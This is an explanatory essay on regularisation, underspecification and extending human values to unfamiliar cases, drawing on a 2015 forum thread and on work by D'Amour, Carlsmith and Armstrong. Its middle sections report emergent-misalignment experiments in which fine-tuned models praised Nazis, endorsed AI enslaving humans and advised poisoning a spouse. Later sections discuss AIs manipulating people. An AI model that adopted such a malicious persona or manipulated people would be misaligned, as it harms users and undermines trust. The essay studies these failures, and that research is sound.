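# Regularising model selection to rule out extrapolations that people would reject

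## Why training data do not settle how a model extrapolates

In machine learning, regularisation means adding a preference to a learner's training so that it favours some models over others that fit the data just as well. Statisticians mostly use it to stop a model from memorising noise. Some people who work on AI safety want to use it for the harder task of keeping a system from answering unfamiliar cases in ways a person would reject.

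Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many rules. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps every possible input to an output. Model selection is the process by which a learner ends up with one of the many hypotheses that fit the examples. Someone may choose the hypothesis deliberately, but often it results from the design of the network, the starting values of its parameters and the number of training steps.

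Suppose a learner has three examples: the input 1 goes with the output 1, 2 with 2, and 3 with 3. The rule f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

f(x) = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number k whatever, because one of the brackets is zero at each of the three inputs. At x = 10 the brackets come to 9, 8 and 7, whose product is 504, so the rule gives 10 + 504k. With k = 1 the answer is 514, and with k = −1 it is −494. Studying the three points more carefully will not help. A fourth point would rule out most of these curves, but then one can multiply the extra term by (x − 4) and start again.

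The usual remedy is to train the learner to minimise a sum:

training loss + λ × penalty

The training loss measures how badly a hypothesis fits the examples, for instance by adding up the squared errors. The penalty is computed from the hypothesis itself and is larger for hypotheses that the designer would rather avoid. It is called the regulariser, a term for anything added to the fit that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others. The factor λ (lambda) sets how much misfit the designer will accept for a given reduction in the penalty.

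Let the penalty be k². All the curves above have a training loss of zero, so the sum is just λk², which is smallest at k = 0 for every positive λ. The size of λ matters when reducing the training loss increases the penalty. This happens if we add a fourth example in which 4 goes with 10. The curve gives 4 + 6k there, so the loss is 36(k − 1)², and the sum is smallest at k = 36/(36 + λ). With λ = 4 that makes k = 0.9, and with λ = 36 it makes k = 0.5. These two curves are 2.4 apart at x = 4 and about 202 apart at x = 10, so a choice of λ that has little effect near the data can have a large effect far from them.

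With the original three points, the penalty selects a single extrapolation, but only because someone preferred k = 0. A penalty of (k − 1)² would have selected 514 just as decisively, and that answer is also consistent with the three examples.

A prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data, can express the same preference. If the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data under a hypothesis, adding the penalty λk² is equivalent to giving each value of k a prior weight proportional to e^(−λk²). A learner has a prior even if nobody specifies one, because any training method reaches some hypotheses more readily than others.

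Researchers call an input out of distribution when it differs in kind from the inputs a model trained on. If a model trained on 1, 2 and 3, an input of 10 is farther away but not different in kind. A photograph from a new type of camera may be out of distribution for a medical classifier. A technology that nobody has invented yet is out of distribution for anything that learned its ethics from present-day examples, and this case led someone to ask for a regulariser.

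### A request from 2015

In the LessWrong post *Concept Safety* (April 2015), Kaj Sotala proposed giving AI systems concepts organised like human ones. He conjectured that each combination of task and kind of data has a best way of organising the data, which people and machines might both arrive at. Developers could also encourage the resemblance directly by training the AI to predict various concepts under the added constraint that a classifier trained on human neural activity could pick out the matching clusters inside the AI.

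A commenter, orthonormal, replied that this missed the hard part, the "truly out-of-sample cases". The worry was that a superhuman AI would have wide freedom in how to classify things that only nanotechnology makes possible, or a general strategy for manipulating human minds that humans cannot grasp, not that it would classify familiar human suffering as "good". A process that picks the best available action may well select one of these edge cases, which formally satisfy a learned rule but are unlike the examples it was learned from. Orthonormal hoped for a clever way to "regularize model selection" so that the models would not include such cases, but had seen nothing of that type.

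Sotala attributed the problem to added dimensions. If a concept has N dimensions and the world gains another, something can meet every old criterion and still differ from what people would want if they knew about the new dimension. In reply, orthonormal agreed but argued that a system with superhuman engineering ability would face incredibly many new dimensions, and that its best guess about human values there would almost surely end in disaster. Sotala was more hopeful, partly because he thought present human values leave some of these extrapolations underdetermined.

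Another participant, Kyre, defended the simpler hope that with a large and varied training set, the rival models of "good" and "bad" become extremely contrived, leaving the human one as the simplest. That may be right, but it depends on the learner's prior. In the polynomial example, adding points doesn't eliminate the rivals. It only makes them longer to write down, so the argument works only if the learner prefers models with shorter descriptions. Kyre's hope is also hard to check because, as the commenter jacob_cannell noted in the same thread, the situations one would most want to test are future hypotheticals, which nobody can test.

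The comment by orthonormal also appeared on a second forum, where a reader asked whether it called for models that are confident about some moral judgements and unsure about edge cases, or for models whose domain excludes edge cases. At x = 10, an unsure model returns a value with a very wide margin of error, whereas a model with a restricted domain, such as one defined only between 1 and 3, returns no value. In both cases, somebody still has to decide what the system should do at x = 10. The reader liked the idea and wanted to combine it with people's views about how to reach a verdict. People who have no confident verdict on a case may still be confident, for instance, that thinking for longer is better than thinking for a short time.

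### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name and measured it in working systems. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many hypotheses with similarly low expected loss on data from the training distribution. Developers normally check a model on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and all of these hypotheses pass that check. If they behave differently on data from other sources, the pipeline returns an arbitrary one of them, even when one would have behaved well.

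D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. For example, some networks that diagnose skin cancer relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicts the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate hypothesis on those images has to use it. Under underspecification, the good hypothesis scores as well as the bad ones, but the developer has no guarantee that training will select it.

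The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard model of contagion, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.4, D = 10 and β = 1.3, D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.3, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 40 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 3 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated such fits, the peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the initial value of D in the fitting procedure. Epidemiologists address this with outside knowledge, which is a well-justified form of regularisation. Studies of the virus in patients inform D, and data on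 how people mix inform β.

In one experiment on deep networks, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on about half of the photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

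The same study also tested a larger classifier, first trained on some 300 million images. It was more accurate than ResNet-50 throughout, but greater accuracy did not reliably bring closer agreement between copies, at least at that size. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50.

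D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical and language models. They trained ten copies of a network that grades eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning, and compared two of them closely. The two copies' confidence matched the true rate of disease about equally well for the four camera types in the training data, but in visibly different ways for a fifth type. They also produced 100 versions of a system that uses BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between the gender a version associated with each profession and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

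Approaching the problem from engineering, they concluded that the field needs flexible ways to constrain training towards the behaviour each application requires, which is close to what orthonormal had asked for. They also thought that such constraints need not reduce ordinary accuracy, which makes sense if the better-behaved hypothesis was already in F*.

### Insecure code and broad malice

An image classifier that fails on pixelated photographs is making mistakes, but a language model can extrapolate in a way that is fluent, competent and malicious. The clearest known example came from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning is a second round of model selection, because a few thousand new examples are compatible with many hypotheses about how the model should answer everything else.

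Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the example by accident in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. No label marked the code as insecure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on these examples and asked it unrelated questions. It praised the Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a woman who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers like these 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning almost never did so.

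Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how common it was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the higher figure comes from eight questions the experimenters picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, while the lower figure comes from 48 questions they had registered beforehand.

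The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control conditions that bear directly on model selection. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the original insecure replies when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. One way to read this is that the original 6,000 examples fit at least two hypotheses: the assistant writes flawed code when someone asks for code, or it is the kind of assistant that harms people without telling them. When the user has asked for the flaw, supplying it is no longer evidence of malice, so the second, broader hypothesis loses its support. Better data can therefore change which hypothesis is selected, but it helps to know which one to guard against, and the experimenters had not expected the broader one.

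A model may favour the broad hypothesis because of its earlier training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found it again after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other fields. Correct advice in the same fields did not produce it. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers then replaced example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment, even though a score carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that general malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation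 of it. In terms of priors, earlier training on human text would have given the malicious hypothesis considerable weight, so the model needed little evidence from the new examples to adopt it.

Later work has reproduced the effect in newer models, although Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of the twelve open models they tried. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4o scored 93.2 originally, 67.7 after training on insecure code and 95.7 after training on secure code. GPT-4.1 fell much further after training on insecure code, from 93.3 to 41.9, but scored 93.6 after training on secure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise gives the reported rate of misaligned responses as about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and roughly 20 per cent for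 GPT-4o.

### Training that changes the weights in a mixture

The insecure code seems to have shifted GPT-4o's mixture of hypotheses towards the malicious one, rather than making it select that hypothesis outright. Most of its answers were still ordinary, and repeated sampling gave a pleasant response one time and a malicious one the next.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model to be such a mixture on purpose. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. Their idealised model combines N fixed policies, each with a weight wᵢ, and reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts, and R̄ the average for the whole mixture. If each weight is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), then following the gradient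 of the average reward changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

so policies that beat the average grow and the others shrink. They prove that every policy short of the maximum reward ends with a weight of zero. They also prove that where several policies tie for the maximum, one that starts with more weight steadily extends its lead over one that starts with less. What a policy does on prompts outside the training set appears nowhere in the formula.

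In the experiment, researchers used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question came with a label, A or B, that was unrelated to its content. The researchers wrote transcripts for two characters, Alice and Bob, who each give their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and declines to answer under label B, and Bob does the reverse. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of these transcripts, split equally between the characters, until it answered as each about half the time. Then they ran reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, with a reward for correct answers and no mention of names. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, on the same questions. When they trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob and stopped answering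 correctly under label A.

The collapse to zero also occurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that replaced the labels with two different question sets. Another variant used six labels and twenty policies, each of which answered under three labels and declined under the other three. Training on A, D and F brought accuracy to about 60 per cent on those labels and to zero on B, C and E. A further variant used years as labels. Training on questions marked 2025 made the model answer for 2025, and then training on 2026 made it answer for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

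Part of this outcome was built into the setup. None of the policies in the last variant answered questions for 2027, so the zero there was certain from the start, and neither Alice nor Bob answered under both labels. Barzdukas and colleagues call the construction deliberately simple and artificial. They offer it as proof that a policy can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere, and make no claim about how often this happens. If the mixture had contained a third character who answered correctly everywhere, training on A alone would have rewarded her exactly as it rewarded Alice. By the result on ties, whichever of the two began with more weight would have pulled ahead, and the reward could not have corrected the outcome. This is the same problem as with k, and a regulariser would have to act on that tie.

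A designer can build in the preference in several ways. One is to penalise complexity, which in the polynomial example means a penalty on k. Another is to make a learned category narrow, so that few new cases count as members, or to let the system abstain and consult a person when it meets a 10. People can rate how plausible they find the hypotheses, and the designer can use those ratings as the prior. If a system might learn to predict what a person would say when it should report what is true, the designer can apply the penalty to how it computes its answers. Training can also include human judgements about which things are alike, or explanations of why a label applies, as further evidence about the intended concept. In fine-tuning, the developer can keep the new model close to the old one on everything that the new examples were not meant to change.

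## What it means for a person to reject an extrapolation

Before any of these methods can use a regulariser to steer a learner away from answers that a person would reject, someone has to decide what counts as rejection. A person may reject an answer as soon as they see it (the verdict on sight) or only after they understand what it involves (the informed verdict). They may also have no settled verdict, because they stay torn however much they learn or because their reply changes with how someone asks the question.

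Suppose the penalty is λ times the share of people who object to an answer. On first seeing two plans, 5 per cent object to plan A and 30 per cent to plan B. After a month of study, 80 per cent object to A and 10 per cent to B. The penalty favours A if it is computed from first reactions, but B if it is computed from informed verdicts. Most people would presumably want it to use the informed verdicts. But nobody has an informed verdict yet on the technologies that worried orthonormal in 2015, so the designer would have to train on a prediction of one.

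Another option is to penalise only answers that people have a settled verdict against, and to leave the learner free everywhere else. The designer then avoids inventing a verdict where none exists. But people also lack settled verdicts about things they have not understood, and a questionnaire answer of "don't know" does not show whether someone did not understand the question or understood it and is undecided.

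### Smiling faces, cellular automata and manipulation

In an old thought experiment in AI safety, a system learns what a smile is from photographs and has the goal of producing as many smiles as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach into smiling faces the size of molecules. People reject this as soon as they hear it described, so their immediate judgement is enough in this case, provided that someone hears the description before the system acts. The designer's question also matters, because people who reject the plan may well say yes if they are shown one of these faces under magnification and asked whether it is a smiling face.

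One edge case of "life" is a pattern that copies itself in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith suggests that there may be no answer to whether such a pattern is alive, and that if there isn't, someone who values life should care correspondingly less about it. He argues that even if the pattern does count as alive, the features that make it an edge case should also give it less of whatever made ordinary living things valuable.

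That seems right for the automaton, but not for edge cases in general. A human mind copied into a computer is an edge case of "person", but if it can suffer, its suffering matters no less because the case is unusual. The automaton can also become harmful as part of a plan. Someone with no opinion on whether the pattern is alive can still firmly object to a system that clears a forest to make room for computers running it. A regulariser based only on the classification would not penalise this.

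Manipulation is the hardest of these cases, because the verdict matters a great deal and is difficult to reach. Carlsmith thinks that people, on reflection, care about the difference between manipulation and legitimate influence, so much that systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs would be an existential catastrophe. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An AI that can predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent can a child's would constantly face such unclear cases.

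Such an AI often couldn't ask people. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is deciding whether an interaction with a million bots, conducted through a complex data structure, is manipulative, but has no way of explaining the situation to a person. In other cases there may be no time to ask. Or the AI may be able to tell that a person will answer A if it presents the question one way and B if it presents it another way, so in asking, it would already be choosing how to influence them.

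A person's immediate verdict on an extrapolation is of little use, because successful manipulation can include winning the victim's approval. Leaving the learner free wherever people have no settled verdict is worse, because it permits exactly the methods that nobody can follow. The remaining option is an informed verdict, but Stuart Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) that nobody can define it formally. He considers relying on the uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but would tell a person nothing, so the AI has to summarise and judge which details are important. For example, it must decide whether to mention the suffering of insects and, if it has concluded that insects feel no pain, whether to leave them out or explain its reasoning.

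"Uncoerced" raises a similar problem. Pointing a gun at someone is coercion, but social and emotional pressures are everywhere, and sometimes people want an AI to use them. A parent would want to hear "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true. They would not want the AI to have created the danger, or to have let it develop when it could have intervened. Armstrong concludes that the phrase is meaningful without being formally definable, and that some ways of informing people are clearly better than others. He adds that, for some future circumstances, people have no criteria yet for what counts as pressuring or tricking someone. An AI that followed people's current values perfectly could therefore lead them into those circumstances without breaking any rule it had learned from them.

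### If the question is open, is every answer acceptable?

In 2015, orthonormal predicted that an AI's best guess about human values would almost surely lead to disaster in a world of new technologies. Sotala replied with a low-confidence hunch that a correctly engineered system could apply old values to new situations by essentially the same process people use. He conceded that this might require a very human-like design, perhaps including a humanoid body.

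He also had an argument that doesn't depend on good engineering. Much of what people value seems to come from reinforcement learning, or what their experience happened to reward, so their present values may not determine the best way to deal with such technologies. If they don't, an AI that extrapolates differently from people has not necessarily done worse, and a wide range of outcomes would be equally good "pretty much by definition".

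When someone can't rank two careers, adding a small bonus to one of them often leaves them just as undecided. If they had valued the careers exactly equally, the bonus would have settled the choice. So having no settled preference is different from thinking two options equally good, and a person who can't rank two futures may still care a great deal about who chooses between them.

People's values can leave a question open and still rule out some answers. The curves from the previous section agree at 1, 2 and 3 and give 10 + 504k at x = 10. People's values might leave open every answer between 0 and 20, which corresponds to values of k between about −0.02 and 0.02. Sotala is right that the learner can pick any curve within that range, but people would still reject the curve with k = 1, which gives 514.

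Orthonormal's pessimism came from the number of new dimensions. The comment gave no calculation, but a made-up example illustrates the effect. Suppose a new technology raises n separate questions, a guess on each is acceptable with probability p, and one unacceptable answer ruins the outcome. The chance of an acceptable outcome is then pⁿ. With p = 0.9, it is about 35 per cent for ten questions and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. If Sotala is right that people's values leave ninety of the hundred open, any answer to those ninety is acceptable, and the chance returns to about 35 per cent.

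The two of them disagree partly about how many questions people's values leave open, and neither offered an estimate. They may also disagree about whether mistakes are independent. A system that has understood what people care about will tend to get many of the questions right together, so pⁿ underestimates its chance of getting them all right. But if the system searches for high-scoring options, the search may steer it towards the questions it has got wrong.

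### Extending concepts as people would

Carlsmith compares philosophy to machine learning. People's intuitions and existing practices show how a concept applies to a limited range of familiar cases, much as training data do for a model. Philosophers then propose general principles and test them on less familiar cases. They adjust either the principles or the intuitions until the two fit, which is called reflective equilibrium. This process can change old judgements as well as produce new ones. For example, someone who thought it was fine to eat meat may decide that it is wrong. A regulariser that held a model to people's initial judgements would treat that conclusion as an error.

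Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct way to extend a concept to new cases. People with different values will disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people who start from the same values may also disagree because they extend them differently. People can still be invested in one way of extending a concept because it is theirs, even if they can't state what it is. This is why Carlsmith wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, not just correct philosophy. Mathematicians on another planet might arrive at our theorems, but he suspects that at least part of ethics is contingent on human psychology. If so, teaching ethics to an AI would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

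The task then has two parts, capability and disposition. The AI must be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have this ability by default. A superintelligence, for example, would know how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new case. The AI must also be disposed to reason that way when it acts, which Carlsmith thinks is the main difficulty. In terms of model selection, the hypothesis that people want would be available to the system, but training would still have to select it to govern behaviour.

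Two features of philosophy might make that selection unusually hard. First, if no answer is objectively right, other kinds of training are less likely to push the system towards the human answer. Second, feedback is poor because we can observe what people come to agree on in ethics but not whether they are right, whereas a forecaster eventually finds out whether a prediction came true. Carlsmith proposes collecting examples of people extending a principle to a live case, using AI to help people evaluate reasoning they couldn't have produced, and running experiments on how AIs' values change when they reflect.

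Carlsmith also argues that the problem is limited. It takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is unacceptable. An AI whose concept of honesty, and way of extending it, were slightly inhuman could still behave honestly wherever it matters, and its concepts need only withstand the optimisation it actually applies to them. Developers could therefore first build AIs that avoid the obvious disasters, then use them to work on the subtler questions. Manipulation is the exception, because the AIs helping with this research could already manipulate the researchers. Carlsmith works on Claude's values at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

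One commenter pointed out that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive and lacks a trustworthy final standard, and that human evaluations may not be safe against superhuman optimisation. The commenter added that if AIs overtook people in most fields while the AIs' philosophy lagged behind or became distorted, it might be too late to stop. The same commenter later saw a narrow way out if the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications. Another commenter objected to building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, because some philosophers reject it as a method. Carlsmith had said only that philosophy typically works that way, but the objection shows that "human-like" does not describe a single procedure.

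### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

Armstrong uses the term "value generalisation" for the ability to extend human values to new situations. His work on it continues what he called concept extrapolation in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). In 2026 he divided approaches to generalisation into naive, guided and explicit.

In naive generalisation, a system applies its existing categories to new cases without changing them. A classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow may learn to detect a light background and then label a husky in snow a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so it draws on their ability to generalise. In explicit generalisation, the system can extend concepts robustly on its own, roughly as people do, and human oversight is helpful but not essential.

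Armstrong wants to build an explicit mechanism into the system's goals from the start. In guided generalisation, each correction supplies a judgement that the system failed to reach by itself, and he sees no reason to expect that enough corrections will produce the missing ability, or produce it before the system learns to deceive. A larger model that can work out what people would conclude is not enough either, since it may pursue something else. This is Carlsmith's problem of disposition, which Armstrong's explicit mechanism is meant to address. Armstrong and Carlsmith differ more over capability, which Armstrong believes current systems lack and may not acquire through scale alone, though he says his programme does not depend on this.

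Armstrong also thinks values are harder to generalise than facts. His follow-up, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice* (August 2026), explains that scientists could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. But an AI that has to prevent suffering can't discard "suffering" when its model of the world changes, so it has to work out what the word now covers.

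According to Armstrong, people generalise by noticing that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, finding concepts that do apply, and weighing them to reach a verdict. He considers language models good at the weighing but unreliable at the earlier steps. To illustrate this, he adapted the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that he fits the definition. Asked who was right, Claude 5 Fable sided with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to the Plato story and recommended using a plucked bird, but did not consider that the small, pale fellow might be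 a plucked bird.

This is a single reply from one model to a prompt that Armstrong acknowledges he wrote to mislead. He reports no comparison with people, many of whom would probably also take a "fellow" to be human. The example is very weak evidence about language models in general. It does illustrate a difficulty for the informed verdict, because the description was entirely accurate of a chicken and could still mislead a reader.

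A commenter objected that the example confuses generalisation with perception. Plato's audience saw the bird, whereas a language model gets only a phrase such as "a featherless biped", which carries around 83 bits of information by the commenter's estimate. Armstrong agreed that adding a system trained to describe scenes could solve this particular problem, but expected that system to fail in other novel situations. Another commenter doubted that language models lack the ability to generalise as people do. This commenter argued that because the models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, their values should extend about as far as people's do and become uncertain where people's would, unless later training spoils them, as it seems to have done in the insecure-code experiments. The first commenter also asked how anyone would verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong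 answered that a good theory of generalisation would allow people to test, and partly prove, that the AI generalises at least as well as a human. No such theory exists yet, and people would still need to decide which human to compare the AI with.

### When people disagree

Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow as a version of the question of whom it should be aligned with. He takes no strong stand on either, assuming only that the answer is some person or group. The commenter who worried about slow feedback thought this left too much out. In their view, philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, reproduce the full range of human traditions in their AIs, or find some compromise, and the commenter found none of these acceptable.

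Training a learner on people's replies does not remove the choice of how to handle their disagreement. Suppose half of the people a designer consults say that the right answer at x = 10 is 514 and the other half say −494. A learner that minimises the squared error over their replies will output 10, the average, which none of them gave. If they instead say yes or no to a proposed action and split evenly, a learner trained to predict their replies will output a probability of 50 per cent. It would output the same figure if they were all undecided and answered by tossing a coin. The two situations call for different responses. Undecided people may want more time or information, while people with firm and opposite views may need a compromise, or an arrangement that lets each group follow its own view.

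A regulariser could avoid taking sides by penalising only what nearly everyone rejects. It would exclude the molecular faces and the flagrant disasters that Carlsmith sets aside as easy, and leave the use of pigs in experiments to some other procedure, such as a vote. This works only if people's agreement is independent of the system it constrains. An AI that can change what people think could satisfy the rule by persuading enough of them to stop objecting, and people may also disagree about whether that persuasion was legitimate.

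## Preferring simple models

Penalising complexity does not require people to judge unfamiliar cases. The designer chooses a measure of complexity, and the learner selects the simplest hypothesis that fits the examples, following Occam's razor. Whether this rules out the extrapolations people would reject depends on the measure chosen.

### Short descriptions and small weights

The most general measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces the hypothesis. The designer can turn it into a prior by giving a hypothesis of length n the weight 2^(−n). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a rule 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. But the length depends on the programming language. A hypothesis's lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits,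 the length of a translator between them, though that number can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of languages. For example, a language could have a one-symbol command for the curve that gives 514 at x = 10, which would make that curve the simplest.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so practical methods use substitutes. A common one is to penalise the sum of the squares of a network's weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and it can have a similar effect without any penalty.

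Armstrong's classifier, trained on photographs of wolves in snow, might score each photograph by computing w₁a + w₂b, where a measures how white the background is and b how wolf-like the animal's shape is. In the training photographs a = 2, b = 1 and the correct score is 2, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit. The intended rule, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, ignores the background. Gradient descent from zero changes w₁ twice as fast as w₂, because a is twice as large as b, and stops at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit, 0.8 compared with 4 for the intended rule. With them, a wolf on grass (a = 0, b = 1) scores only 0.4, and an empty snowfield (a = 2, b = 0) scores 1.6.

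The result depends on where training starts. In the polynomial example, the error on the three points does not depend on k, so gradient descent leaves k at its initial value, whether 0 or 1. Deep networks are harder to analyse, but researchers have known for years that they can rely on the easier of two signals. In 2020 Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that each half indicated the class, and found that the trained networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

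In 2015 Kyre hoped that varied data would make the human concept of "bad" the simplest one left. This works against a rival that only lists a verdict for each example. If the human concept takes 10,000 bits to describe and the list takes one bit per example, the list is longer once there are more than 10,000 examples. But a rival that is a general rule doesn't get longer as examples are added. In the comments on Sotala's post, Houshalter had suggested that "good" might mean whatever the programmer calls good, in which case the AI could torture the programmer into repeating the word. Kyre answered that the training set would contain pictures of torture labelled "bad". Those pictures don't separate the two rules, because a person supplied the labels and a rule that predicts labels fits all of them. A preference for simplicity selects the intended rule only if what people care about takes fewer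 bits to describe than how they label things.

Learning theory offers a reason to trust short rules that fit. There are about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 200 random examples with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion, so the chance that any of the two million is this wrong and still fits is at most 0.15 per cent. The same bound holds for any two million rules listed in advance, however long they are. Daniel Herrmann has argued that this branch of theory gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, and that equally efficient "Anti-Occam" algorithms could favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he omits parts of the definition that rule such algorithms out, though they too see Occam algorithms as a practical tool and not as a justification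 for believing simpler theories. This dispute matters little for unfamiliar cases, because "a tenth of all inputs" refers to inputs from the same source as the examples.

### Do efficient learners end up with the same concepts?

Preferring simple models would be much safer if the simplest way to organise the world were also the human way. In the same 2015 thread, jacob_cannell argued that it more or less has to be. He reasoned that there is only one optimal solution, apart from equivalent encodings, for a given dataset, set of constraints and criterion of success, and that learners have less room to differ as they approach it. He gave the example of the visual cortex, whose first stage breaks images into small striped patches called Gabor filters. Most machine vision systems learn a similar first stage from natural images.

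That claim is too strong, because all the curves in the polynomial example are optimal on their three points but are not encodings of one another. A stricter criterion could break the tie, but people and machines would have to share it. Sotala noted that the argument also assumes that the same organisation is best for both living cells and digital computers, and that evolution brought the brain close to it. He expected the brain to fall well short of it on recent tasks such as abstract mathematics. Another participant, torekp, asked whether anyone knew the brain's criteria well enough to build them into an AI.

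John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a different reason to expect convergence. Most details of a physical system have no predictable effect on anything far away. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise swamps the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse. A robot in the mouse's place would need the same few quantities, so it should arrive at the same summary of the cat. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on this programme, and lists recent theory from Wentworth and David Lorell and from Sam Eisenstat. Much of the earlier mathematics holds only for infinitely large systems, and there have been few experiments.

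The hypothesis also covers only the inputs to human values, not the values themselves. A commenter on *The natural abstraction hypothesis: implications and evidence* corrected its summary on this point, explaining that Wentworth claimed the things people care about are natural abstractions. A machine could have our concepts of a person and of pain and still rank outcomes in a way we would hate.

Experiments on trained networks have mostly tested a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so researchers can give two networks matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and compare the lists. Global measures compare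 how similar the lists are for every pair of inputs in one network with how similar they are in the other. Local measures count how many of each input's nearest neighbours, say the ten nearest, the two networks share.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on such measures even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width, the length of the lists. On global measures, the score expected by chance rises roughly with width divided by the number of inputs. On measures of shared neighbours, the chance score is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,001, that is 1 per cent. The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer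 networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, and the best of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

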